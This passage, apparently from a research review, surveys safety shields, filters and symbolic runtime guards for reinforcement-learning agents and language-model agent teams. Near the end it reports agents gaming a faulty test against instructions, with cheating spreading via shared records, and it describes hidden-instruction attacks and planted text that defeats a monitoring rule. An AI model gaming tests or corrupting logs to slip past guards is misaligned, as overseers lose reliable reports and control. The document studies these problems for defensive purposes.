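The ray mask did at least as well as projection on every task, but both did much worse than training without a guard on the quadrotor. Walter and colleagues attribute this to lost gradients, because the best actions in that task are mostly safe and the policy only has to find them. With an added distance term, projection performed as well as unguarded training. A ray mask that leaves safe actions mostly unchanged, combined with the same term, gave the best result on the quadrotor and converged in every run.

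These rankings depend on the learning algorithm. On the energy task, PPO, a common algorithm, averaged −2,293 with projection and −339,006 with the ray mask. Another algorithm, SAC, balanced the pendulum well without a guard, scoring −14, but scored −1,083 with projection. SAC uses the probability of the action it chose, and the researchers suspect that it fails because the guard executes a different action. Projection also slowed training by a factor of about 5, and the ray mask by a factor of 8 to 10.

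The simplest correction replaces the agent's proposed action with a random safe action or a fixed emergency manoeuvre. In tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms, ahead of projection and masking. Penalising the agent for each intervention improved the results further. Replacement may do better because projection often turns an unsafe action into a nearly ideal one, while a random substitute is usually worse than what the agent could have chosen. The agent would then have a reason to stay within the safe range even without a penalty.

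### When a filter costs no performance

These difficulties might suggest that agents pay for safety with worse performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that they don't have to, under these conditions:

- The filter is perfect. It corrects an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which safety can be kept forever, and its substitute never does so.
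- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays on after training.

The proof rests on a simple observation. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter returns for proposal a in state s, and let Q(s, b) be the future reward from executing action b and then acting as well as possible. A perfect filter lets every safe action through unchanged and never returns an unsafe one, so

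max over all proposals a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions b of Q(s, b)

The left side is the best an agent can do behind the filter, and the right side is the best it could do if it knew and obeyed all the safety rules. The two are equal in every state, so the best policy behind the filter earns as much as the best safe policy. As with a fixed shield, an algorithm that provably converges without the filter also converges behind it, as long as it explores enough.

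The theorem is compatible with action aliasing because it concerns the best policy that exists behind the filter, and aliasing can stop a learner from finding that policy. Markgraf and colleagues proved a similar equality for their two options, but some of their training runs still failed. The theorem also uses the best safe policy as its baseline, so the filter still rules out the fastest route if it leads through a forbidden area.

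Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They used two filters, both based on a learned emergency policy:

- A value-based filter used a network's estimate of whether the car could still stay safe.
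- A rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the emergency policy, and approved the action only if the car could safely come to a stop within 100 steps.

Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation or ordinary training in which a violation ended the episode. Both filters led to returns at least as high as those two methods, and on the circle task the rollout-based filter did significantly better. A car that drives fast near a wall has many chances to crash, so a filter that prevents crashes leaves more time for useful practice.

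These results agree with the theorem but don't quite test it, because neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter made mistakes, and the rollout-based filter rejects any action from which its emergency policy fails, even if another manoeuvre would have worked. The violation counts also exclude the emergency policy's training, which took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the driving tasks.

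### Can the guard come off after training?

The theorem does not cover a policy without its filter, and its proof suggests that such a policy could be unsafe. Suppose the best safe acceleration is exactly 0.5. Behind the filter, a policy that proposes 0.5 and a policy that proposes 2 earn the same reward, so both are optimal. The reward does not favour the policy that proposes 0.5, even though only that one is safe without the filter.

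The number of interventions roughly indicates how much a trained policy relies on its filter. On the quadrotor task, policies that Markgraf and colleagues trained with a plain filter in the environment triggered it about 194 times per episode, apparently on nearly every step. With the largest penalty, this fell to 46 and the return improved. On the house energy task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the average return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task, interventions rose from 84 to 97 per episode with the largest penalty, and the return fell from −34.2 to −48.1.

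A policy that never triggers its filter during testing could still trigger it in a state the test didn't reach. Only a test with the filter off would show how such a policy behaves, and even that would cover only the situations that came up.

To separate a guard's effect during training from its effect afterwards, researchers need to turn it on and off independently in each phase. They also need to repeat every combination, because reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) used this design. Run-time assurance is another name for a guard that monitors a controller and changes its unsafe commands. The study trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each combination. The *Snake* comparison provides little evidence by that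 standard.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a more recent ablation on controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save communication. Disabling the guard and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed two to three times as far from their targets by one measure. The guard and penalty together clearly helped, but disabling both at once doesn't show which of them the controllers needed.

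Walter and colleagues warn that a policy trained without a guard may come to depend on unsafe actions or states. If a guard added later blocks them, the policy may perform poorly or fail because it never learned a safe alternative. This didn't happen in *Snake*, where adding the shield raised the unshielded policy's wins from 870 to 913. But a snake that can't take one corridor can usually take another, while a robot that has only practised a route through a forbidden area may stop at the area's edge.

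### What changes when several agents learn

All the experiments in this section trained a single learner, even in *Snake*, which has two players. The evidence on informed shields, action aliasing, ray masks and the optimality theorem therefore comes from environments that did not adapt to the agent.

In the team experiments described earlier, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalised agents whose actions the shield corrected, and Choi and colleagues found that training air taxis with a filter alone led to more near-collisions at a crossing. Both groups left the guard on during testing, so their results don't show what the agents would have done without it. Chatterji and Acar's public goods game gives more direct evidence. Agents without a shield layer contributed more when they shared a network with agents that had one, so training behind the layer did change the underlying policy. Markgraf and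 colleagues also cite two multi-agent systems that penalise corrections, one for robot navigation and one for managing electricity demand.

Agents trained together behind a filter can learn bad habits that a single agent can't. In the narrow aisle from the section on moving robots, robot 1 was driving towards robot 2, and the filter required a combined deceleration of 1.18 m/s². When neither robot proposed to change its speed, the filter split the deceleration equally, at 0.59 m/s² each. If robot 1 instead proposes to speed up at 0.5 m/s², the filter again changes both proposals by the same amount, this time 0.84 m/s². Robot 1 then brakes at only 0.34 m/s², while robot 2 has to back away at 0.84 m/s².

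If each robot is rewarded for its own progress, robot 1 has gained by making a more dangerous proposal. The filter still keeps the robots apart, but training with it teaches robot 1 to make such proposals. Penalizing the size of the correction doesn't solve this, because the filter has corrected both robots equally and they receive the same penalty. Robot 2's penalty has doubled although its proposal hasn't changed, and the easiest way for it to reduce the penalty is to propose backing away. A fairer penalty would have to depend on how much each robot's proposal contributed to the danger.

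The optimality theorem also needs conditions that teams rarely meet. It requires an environment that doesn't change, but each robot's environment includes teammates that are still learning. The theorem could apply to a central learner that controls the whole team, or to cars that train one at a time while the others keep their policies fixed. It also requires a perfect filter, which lets every safe action through, whereas separate masks usually have to block some safe joint actions, as they did for the two carts. If the best plan needs one of the blocked actions, training behind those masks can't find it.

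## Why do trained policies gather at the edge of what is allowed, and what breaks there?

If the robot whose filter allows acceleration up to 0.5 m/s² earns more reward the faster it accelerates, both up to that limit and beyond it, its best option is to accelerate at exactly 0.5 m/s². Many tasks similarly reward speed, short routes and small gaps between vehicles, all of which safety rules limit, so a well-trained policy may end up doing as much as the rules permit.

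### Why the best policy spends its whole budget

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that maximises its expected reward under an average-cost budget, meaning that its expected cost must not exceed d. The paper proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward would exceed the budget, then every best policy within the budget has an expected cost of exactly d, the edge of what is allowed.

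The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the budget is 5, and someone claims that the best policy within it earns 10 at a cost of 3. A reckless policy earns 20 at a cost of 15. An agent that follows the reckless policy in one episode out of six, chosen at random, and the first policy in the rest has an average cost of 5 and earns about 11.7. This is within the budget and more than 10, so the claim is false. The same argument works against any policy that leaves part of its budget unspent. In a model with finitely many states and actions, a single policy can always match the mixture's averages.

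The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. Fan and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that steers towards the limit. Write J_C for the expected cost, and g_r and g_c for the directions in which small changes to the policy raise reward and cost fastest. Each update moves the policy in the direction

[g_r − (g_r·g_c / |g_c|²) g_c] − η (J_C − d) g_c / |g_c|

The part in square brackets raises the reward without changing the cost, to a first approximation. The rest lowers the cost when it is above d and raises it when it is below d, and η sets the strength of this correction. With exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the cost provably converges to d.

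In a simulated navigation task, this algorithm earned the most reward and kept the cost near the limit, while two earlier algorithms kept it well below the limit. This is only one task with one agent, but it shows that trained policies don't always gather at the edge. Some stay below the limit because their algorithms leave part of the allowed cost unused, and a better algorithm removes that unintended margin.

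### Does the argument carry over to masks?

The mixing step fails for a hard constraint, because an agent that follows a reckless policy in one episode out of six still breaks the rule. The best safe policy may also stay far from the edge of what is allowed. For example, if the shortest route to a depot goes through a forbidden room and the next shortest is a corridor on the other side of the building, a robot following the best safe policy takes the corridor and never goes near the room.

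Policies are still drawn to the edge in tasks where the reward keeps rising up to and past it. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues built such a task in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A cart must stay between positions −1 and 1, but its reward peaks at position 1.2. They solved the task exactly for all 60,379 states, without neural networks. They also worked out the best policy without the safety rule, then added different guards to that policy.

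None of the guarded policies broke the rule. With a hard mask, the cart's total reward was 0.30 lower on average than under the best safe policy, in a task where one step can earn at most 1. With a filter that replaced each unsafe action with the safest one, it was 0.45 lower. Both policies had ranked their actions as if the cart could later cross the edge.

### Sound edges and approximate ones

A sound guard keeps a policy safe even if the policy spends all its time in the last safe state, as the shield theorem predicts.

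An approximate guard makes errors, for example because its labels come from a camera. Most are harmless. The cart's shield from earlier sections allows the same actions at gaps of 10 and 11, so confusing the two changes nothing. A small misreading can turn a blocked action into a permitted one only near the edge of what is allowed, where a reward-seeking policy may spend much of its time.

Suppose the cart is approaching a parked cart at speed 1. The shield lets the moving cart hold its speed at a gap of 2 but makes it brake at a gap of 1, the last safe cell. The sensor is perfect except in that cell, where it reads the gap as 2 with probability 1%.

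One policy holds its speed until the shield blocks it, so it reaches the last cell on every approach. Usually the shield makes it brake there. But if the sensor reads 2, the shield lets the cart hold its speed, and it crashes. The chance of at least one crash in 100 approaches is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Another policy, with the same shield and sensor, brakes as soon as the reading is 3 or less. It stops with a gap of 3 and never crashes, because it never enters the cell where the sensor fails. An engineer could record a million safe approaches with this cautious policy and still have no evidence about whether the shield works with the other one.

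The rewards determine which of these policies training favours. If every cell closer to the parked cart earns one point, the bold policy gains about two points per approach. The penalty for a crash then has to exceed about 200 points for the cautious policy to do better. If the sensor failed only once in a thousand approaches, the penalty would have to exceed about 2,000 points, and the learner would have far fewer crashes to learn from.

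A guard's permanent errors can be worse than random ones. If the guard wrongly blocks a safe route, the policy loses some reward and goes another way, but if the guard wrongly permits a dangerous shortcut, the policy can learn to use it every time. Training therefore tends to steer agents towards the errors that permit too much, unless the resulting violations reduce the reward enough.

There is little direct evidence of this effect in teams. The closest is that Choi and colleagues' air taxis had more near-collisions after training with a filter alone, but conflicts between several vehicles could explain that without any sensor error. A direct test would record each agent's remaining safety margin at every step and compare teams trained with and without the guard.

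### Learned safety estimates grow towards the reward

Rao and colleagues also developed a method that learns its own safety estimate while it learns the task. One network predicts how close the current policy will come to breaking the rule. A second network predicts the reward, but the safety estimate caps this prediction. In simplified form,

value = min(expected reward, K × safety margin)

where K sets how many points a unit of margin is worth. Where the cap applies, the agent can raise its value only by becoming safer.

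A state counts as safe in this method only if the current policy would stay safe from there, so the safe set grows as the policy improves. It grows first towards states with high reward. In one test, a cart balancing a pole earned reward for moving to the right and had to stay within 0.8 m of the centre. The estimated safe set expanded towards the right-hand limit first, and the trained policy moved the cart to that limit and kept it there.

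This growth helps because the agent collects most of its data in the region it will use. But the agent also operates at the newest part of the estimated boundary, where an error matters most. Plots of the safe set can't show which effect is larger, because that requires comparing the estimate's errors near the boundary with its errors elsewhere.

In eight of the eleven test environments, simulated robots earned more for moving faster but had to obey a speed limit, while an adversary pushed them around. The reward therefore drove them towards the limit. The method still averaged at most 0.02 violations per episode in these environments, and at most 0.03 in the other three. One Lagrangian method averaged between 0.36 and 153 violations in the speed-limit environments, and another between 0 and 17.

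These results show that a learned guard can work well near the edge, but with no hard guarantee. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict safety proof holds for the exact version but not when neural networks are used. The proof also doesn't cover what the agent does while it is still learning.

### Keeping a distance from the edge

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. In the cart example, the shield could treat every reading as possibly one cell too long and brake the cart at a reading of 2. Training may then push the policy to the new edge, but a one-cell error would be harmless. If the sensor reads 3 at a gap of 2, the cart moves one cell further and brakes at the next reading.

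The margin must cover the largest error that matters, and it takes up space. One extra cell between carts adds nine cells to a queue of ten, and in a narrow aisle a margin can make the task impossible. Wu and colleagues' proof about leaky corners also shows that no fixed margin between pairs is enough for every team size. Making better use of the sensor sometimes takes less space. A cart that has moved one cell since a correct reading of 2 can't still be at 2, so a shield that stored the last reading could catch the error without giving up any space.

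In Rao and colleagues' method, a low K acts like a wide margin because the cap applies further from the edge. In the exactly solved cart task, the agent lost no reward with K = 20,000, but it lost 0.54 on average with K = 10,000 and 5.6 with K = 1,000. If δ is the smallest safety margin that any safe policy reaches and R is the highest reward per step, their theory guarantees the best safe reward when K is at least

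(2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ)

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 10,100. Halving δ doubles the required K. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the edge, no finite K is enough for the guarantee. With neural networks, a very large K can make training unstable, as happened with one of the walking robots.

Designers can also train on behaviour from well inside the limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed log of past runs. A common approach is to train a model to imitate runs with a given total cost, then request a run whose total cost equals the limit. The log may contain few such runs, and a small error in imitating one is enough to exceed the limit. In a simplified driving task with a speed limit of 10, a model trained only on runs at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often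 drove too fast.

Su and colleagues discard the runs that exceed the limit and relabel the others as if each had started with the full budget. If the limit is 10 and a run used 4, its remaining budget now falls from 10 to 6 instead of from 4 to 0. When the model later gets a budget of 10, it can draw on all the safe runs in the log.

The method stayed within the limit in 35 of 38 tasks. Across 21 navigation and speed-limit tasks, its average cost was 0.73 times the limit, compared with 1.06 for an earlier method of the same type. Its average reward was also lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.54. In two tasks where a car drives in circles, its cost was about twice the limit.

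A margin also has to exceed the errors that build up during a run. Suppose a run has H steps that cost at most C each, the model's cost prediction is off by at most σ per step on average, and its planned cost is m below the limit. If m is greater than σH, then

P(cost within the limit) ≥ 1 − exp(−(m − σH)² / (2HC²))

With 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, the errors can add up to 10. A margin of 20 then guarantees a probability of only 39%, and a margin of 40 guarantees 98.9%. Su and colleagues print this bound with a margin twice as large as their stated assumption supports.

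### What charges for interventions can fix

Penalizing the policy whenever the guard intervenes doesn't create a margin, because a policy at the edge of what is allowed incurs no penalty. The penalty is also missing when the guard is wrong. If the sensor reads 2 when the cart is in the last safe cell, the guard lets the cart hold its speed and no penalty applies. A penalty that starts earlier, such as one for moving at any reading below 3, would discourage the policy from approaching the edge. But the designer has to balance it against the reward, and too large a penalty would stop the cart from doing its job.

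Penalties are more useful for teaching a policy to plan around a rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested this with a small version of *Pac-Man* in which eating a ghost earned 200 points but broke a rule. A logic program determined which actions the rule forbade. It could block those actions during play, penalize the agent for them during training, or do both.

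| Training | Guard during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 0.000 |
| Reward and charges | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Reward and charges | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The guard alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts, but the agent won far fewer games because it had not learned to play without eating them. With penalties alone, the agent still ate one ghost in every seven games. With both, the agent won the most games and committed one violation in 1,000 games, when it ran into a ghost just as the ghost became edible.

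### Keeping the rule and missing its purpose

These remedies depend on the edge being in the right place. A rule only approximates what its designer wants, and a policy can also learn to exploit the difference. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counts covered cells as clean. A robot trained on the sensor's score reached 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt to the bin.

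Osei then charged the robot two points each time it covered dirt, and two points if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The new robot also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. These charges fit the problem exactly. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or kept, so

gain in sensor score = deliveries + charged events

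The new robot delivered two of its three pieces of dirt and ended the episode with one undelivered. One of the two tricks therefore survived, although Osei describes the gaming as eliminated.

The equation also implies that if a hard guard limited the charged events to K per episode, the number of deliveries would always be at least the gain in the sensor's score minus K. With K = 0, every gain would be real. But a robot that did nothing would also satisfy this guarantee, and Osei did not test a hard guard.

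The remedy required Osei to know both tricks in order to write the charges, and the robot also trained on 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the original robot. The original robot also trained for fewer episodes, apparently without demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the charges contributed. The experiment covered one robot on one layout.

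In a team, a rule can also leave out someone who bears the risk. In the narrow aisle, the filter keeps two robots 3 m apart by making robot 2 back away from robot 1. If the rule mentions only robots and a person is standing behind robot 2, the filter prevents a collision between the robots but makes robot 2 more likely to hit the person, even though both robots follow the rule. The shielded *Snake* players that cut off their opponents are only weak evidence that guards shift risk to others, because the players' rewards encouraged that tactic. Adding people to the rule would help, but the guard would then need to detect them, model their movements and block more actions.

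### Exceptions that an agent can trigger

Many rules have exceptions, which create another kind of edge. Neufeld gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if doing so is safe. To apply this rule, a program also needs a statement that turning right counts as proceeding and a definition of "safe", such as staying more than a metre from other objects.

An agent may be able to deliberately bring about an exception to a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. For example, suppose a tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. If it earns reward for carrying passengers, it can wait at a stop to pick up more of them, become late and then speed. In another example, a building is allowed to buy energy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a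 shared pool. It takes slightly less than it needs, then buys cheap energy from the grid and stores it until prices rise.

A shield wouldn't prevent either trick. The tram's rule is "always, if the tram is speeding, it is late", and the tram satisfies it at every step.

Alcaraz's remedy is to determine whether the agent caused the exception. The agent learns how likely each action is to trigger an exception, and it counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. In the simplest version of the method, the agent first avoids violations, then avoids using exceptions for which it is responsible, and only then maximises reward, so the tram leaves on time.

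Alcaraz compared three versions of the method on six small, hand-built cases. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and all six. The simplest version failed when a car drove on the pavement to get around an obstacle even though a legal detour existed. It also failed when a building used less energy to share some with its neighbours. The building had a good reason to trigger the exception, but the method still stopped it from buying energy afterwards.

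The version that handled all six cases needs the designer to list the agent's legitimate goals, so that it can recognise good reasons. It also has more quantities to learn, and people may disagree about which reasons are good enough. To build the same distinction into a shield, a designer would have to record both whether the tram is late and why, which would make the model larger.

Simpler changes to the rule cause other problems. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man unconditional permission to eat ghosts, agents trained with charges went back to eating 0.851 per game, as many as agents trained on reward alone. Removing exceptions altogether would stop the tram from making up for delays it didn't cause and a car from driving onto the pavement to let a fire engine pass.

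## Do symbolic guards hold for teams of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that reads a request, then repeatedly calls a tool, such as a program that issues refunds, or writes a message to a user or another agent. These agents lack much of what the earlier guards relied on. A tool call can contain any text, whereas a robot may have only five moves. Nobody can write down a transition function for customers, websites and other agents, so no program can compute a winning region. The safety rule also usually starts as a paragraph of company policy instead of a formula.

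A guard can still sit between the agent and its tools. Before a call runs, the guard checks it against the rule and the history of earlier calls, then allows or blocks it. For many rules, the guard needs no model of the world because blocking a call is always safe. For example, an agent that must not issue a refund too early can always comply by not issuing it. The cart's shield had to look ahead because a moving cart can reach a state where every action ends in a crash.

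### From a policy sentence to a blocked call

Suppose a shop has the policy "no refund before identity is verified". Turning it into a guard takes four steps:

1. The designer chooses symbols that the guard can read from tool calls. Here, verified(c) becomes true when the identity tool reports success for customer c, and refund(c) is true when the agent proposes a refund to c.
2. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic: always, for every customer c, refund(c) implies that verified(c) became true at an earlier step.
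3. A program translates the formula into an automaton. Each customer starts as "not verified" and moves to "verified" after a successful check. A refund to an unverified customer leads to the error state.
4. While the agent works, the guard updates the automaton after every tool result and blocks any call that would lead to the error state.

Here is how the guard would handle one session:

| Step | Proposed call | Verdict | What happens |
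| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refund Ana | Block | The agent gets a message that it must verify Ana first |
| 2 | Verify Ana | Allow | The check fails, so Ana stays unverified |
| 3 | Refund Ana | Block | The agent gets the same message |
| 4 | Verify Ana | Allow | The check succeeds |
| 5 | Refund Ben | Block | Only Ana is verified |
| 6 | Refund Ana | Allow | Ana gets her money |

Small mistakes in the translation would let some of the blocked calls through. Step 3 would pass if verified(c) meant only that the agent had called the identity tool, and step 5 would pass if the formula left out the customer. The policy sentence is unclear on both points, and on whether a check from last week still counts.

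As with a shield, the guarantee holds whatever the language model outputs, but it depends on similar assumptions. Every refund must go through this tool, the identity tool's reports must be true, and the formula must express what the shop meant.

### How many rules can code enforce?

Many developers never write rules precise enough to translate into symbolic guards. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of language-model agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

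Hong and colleagues then examined the policies for three narrow jobs: airline bookings, an in-car assistant and medical records. The medical benchmark had no policy, so they had language models generate one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was 94% for the car, 82% for the airline and 60% for the medical records. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five needed a guard that tracks the order of calls or the flow of information.

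The other 33 requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably recognise an explicit request. A designer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", which code can enforce, but this rule doesn't quite serve the purpose of the original requirement.

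The researchers also ran agents with and without guards for the enforceable rules. Both groups of agents had the full policy in their instructions.

| Job and model | Runs that broke a rule, no guard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

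With the guard on, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this was guaranteed because the same checks defined and blocked the violations. The completion rates, which are more informative, rose in every row, although only the gains for the car and the medical records were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents do better because the explanation returned with a blocked call helps them find a permitted alternative. Newer models may break fewer rules without a guard, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o.

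Guards don't always help this much. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. But in most of the settings tested, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and safely, because they often reached their goal by another unsafe path.

### Rules about the history of calls

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built ContrAgent, a general version of the refund guard. Its contracts resemble those between reinforcement-learning agents, but each one covers a single agent. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment, such as "the policy service supplies valid authorisations", with a guarantee about the agent's calls. A language model drafts the formulas from written policies, and people review the drafts before use.

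They tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. The policy permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

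When a weaker model ran the agent, instructions alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is expected because the guard's verdict doesn't depend on which model runs the agent. However, the contracts caught only about 75% of recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, mostly because they did not cover every rule. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent test would be useful.

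Some rules, such as "after every refund, send a confirmation", require an action instead of forbidding one. A guard can't enforce these rules by blocking calls. ContrAgent reminds the agent and records a failure if the session ends without the confirmation.

Rules of this kind also bring back the need to look ahead. Suppose one contract requires a confirmation message immediately after each refund, another allows at most two messages per session, and an agent that has already sent two messages proposes a refund. ContrAgent would allow the refund because it checks each contract separately, and each could still be satisfied on its own. The agent would then have to send a third message, which the second contract forbids. This is the software equivalent of a leaky corner. ContrAgent's search for conflicting contracts wouldn't find this conflict, because a session with fewer messages satisfies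 both.

Other rules depend on which object a step used. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds moving objects in dashcam video and must check its estimate of the camera's motion before using that estimate in a later step. In one run, the agent checked the final output but never the estimate, so it broke the rule even though each call looked fine.

VIGIL records the arguments and results of every call. A language model translates the written rules into a formal policy language, and a solver then looks for a call that breaks them. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 harmless runs. Two other systems mainly check the pending call. AgentSpec caught 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms, while Progent caught 40 and raised 47.

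Li and colleagues trace VIGIL's misses to scripts that performed several steps within one call, which kept those steps out of the log. The false alarms came from errors in translating the rules for the solver. In one case, the language model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes. The solver correctly applied the mistranslated rule, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single event.

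### What the log leaves out

A history guard depends on the log just as a robot's shield depends on its sensors. If the shop's log showed calls to the identity tool but not their results, the guard couldn't tell the failed check in step 2 from the successful one in step 4.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) presents five general rules and tests them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Each rule requires approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

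The logic was sound, but none of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Better log parsing couldn't fix this, because AgentDojo's users send one message at the start and can't approve anything afterward. In another benchmark, where users keep talking to the agent, 52.5% of runs contained an approval before the agent changed any data.

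More specific rules worked better where the log contained the necessary details. One rule for banking tasks flagged a payment only if its recipient had never appeared in the account data. This reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates are based on only 25 harmless banking runs, but the same comparison across many models also showed a clear drop in false alarms.

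Attackers may be able to corrupt the log. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could defeat the recipient rule in most of the cases the rule would otherwise have flagged. Trusting only answers to lookups the agent had actually made stopped the attacks they tested, without adding false alarms. All these results come from old recordings, so they don't show how an agent would react to being blocked.

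### Checking how a team coordinates

Language-model agents that work at the same time can interfere with each other even if the guard permits each call. One agent may wait forever for a message that nobody will send, or two may each hold a file that the other needs. A full model of at least the coordination is available here, because the designers choose the team's locks and message channels.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to repair a team's plan before the agents start. A language model writes a protocol that defines each agent's steps, the files it may lock and the messages it may send. A model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events, then searches for deadlocks and other coordination errors. If it finds one, it returns the exact sequence of events that caused it, which the language model uses to fix the protocol. In a typical error,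 a coordinating agent finishes after receiving the expected number of messages, but another agent retries a failed step and sends one more message, which no agent is left to receive.

The method produced an error-free protocol for all 48 test tasks, each with between three and seven agents. Thirty of the protocols passed the first check, and none needed more than four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute. The guarantee holds only for a limited number of waiting messages and doesn't cover the quality of the agents' work.

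Xia and colleagues then put each agent's steps into its instructions, and a monitor blocked any message or lock not in the protocol. On 15 tasks, teams got stuck in 31.1% of runs with unrepaired protocols and 14.1% with verified ones. Teams with verified protocols still got stuck because the monitor doesn't check the order of steps, so an agent can send a permitted message at the wrong time. The proof covers only teams that follow the whole protocol.

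Across all 48 tasks, teams with the monitor got stuck in 8.8% of runs and met every objective in 81.5%. With a stricter central mediator that handled all locks and messages, teams got stuck in 4.5% of runs but met every objective in only 44.7%, because the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

### When agents copy each other

None of these guards controls what agents learn from reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

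Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. No model was trained during the experiments, so the agents were imitating what they read.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a language model reviewed each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the record shows them a method that gets past the test. Rejection removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method.

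A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted in the record. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

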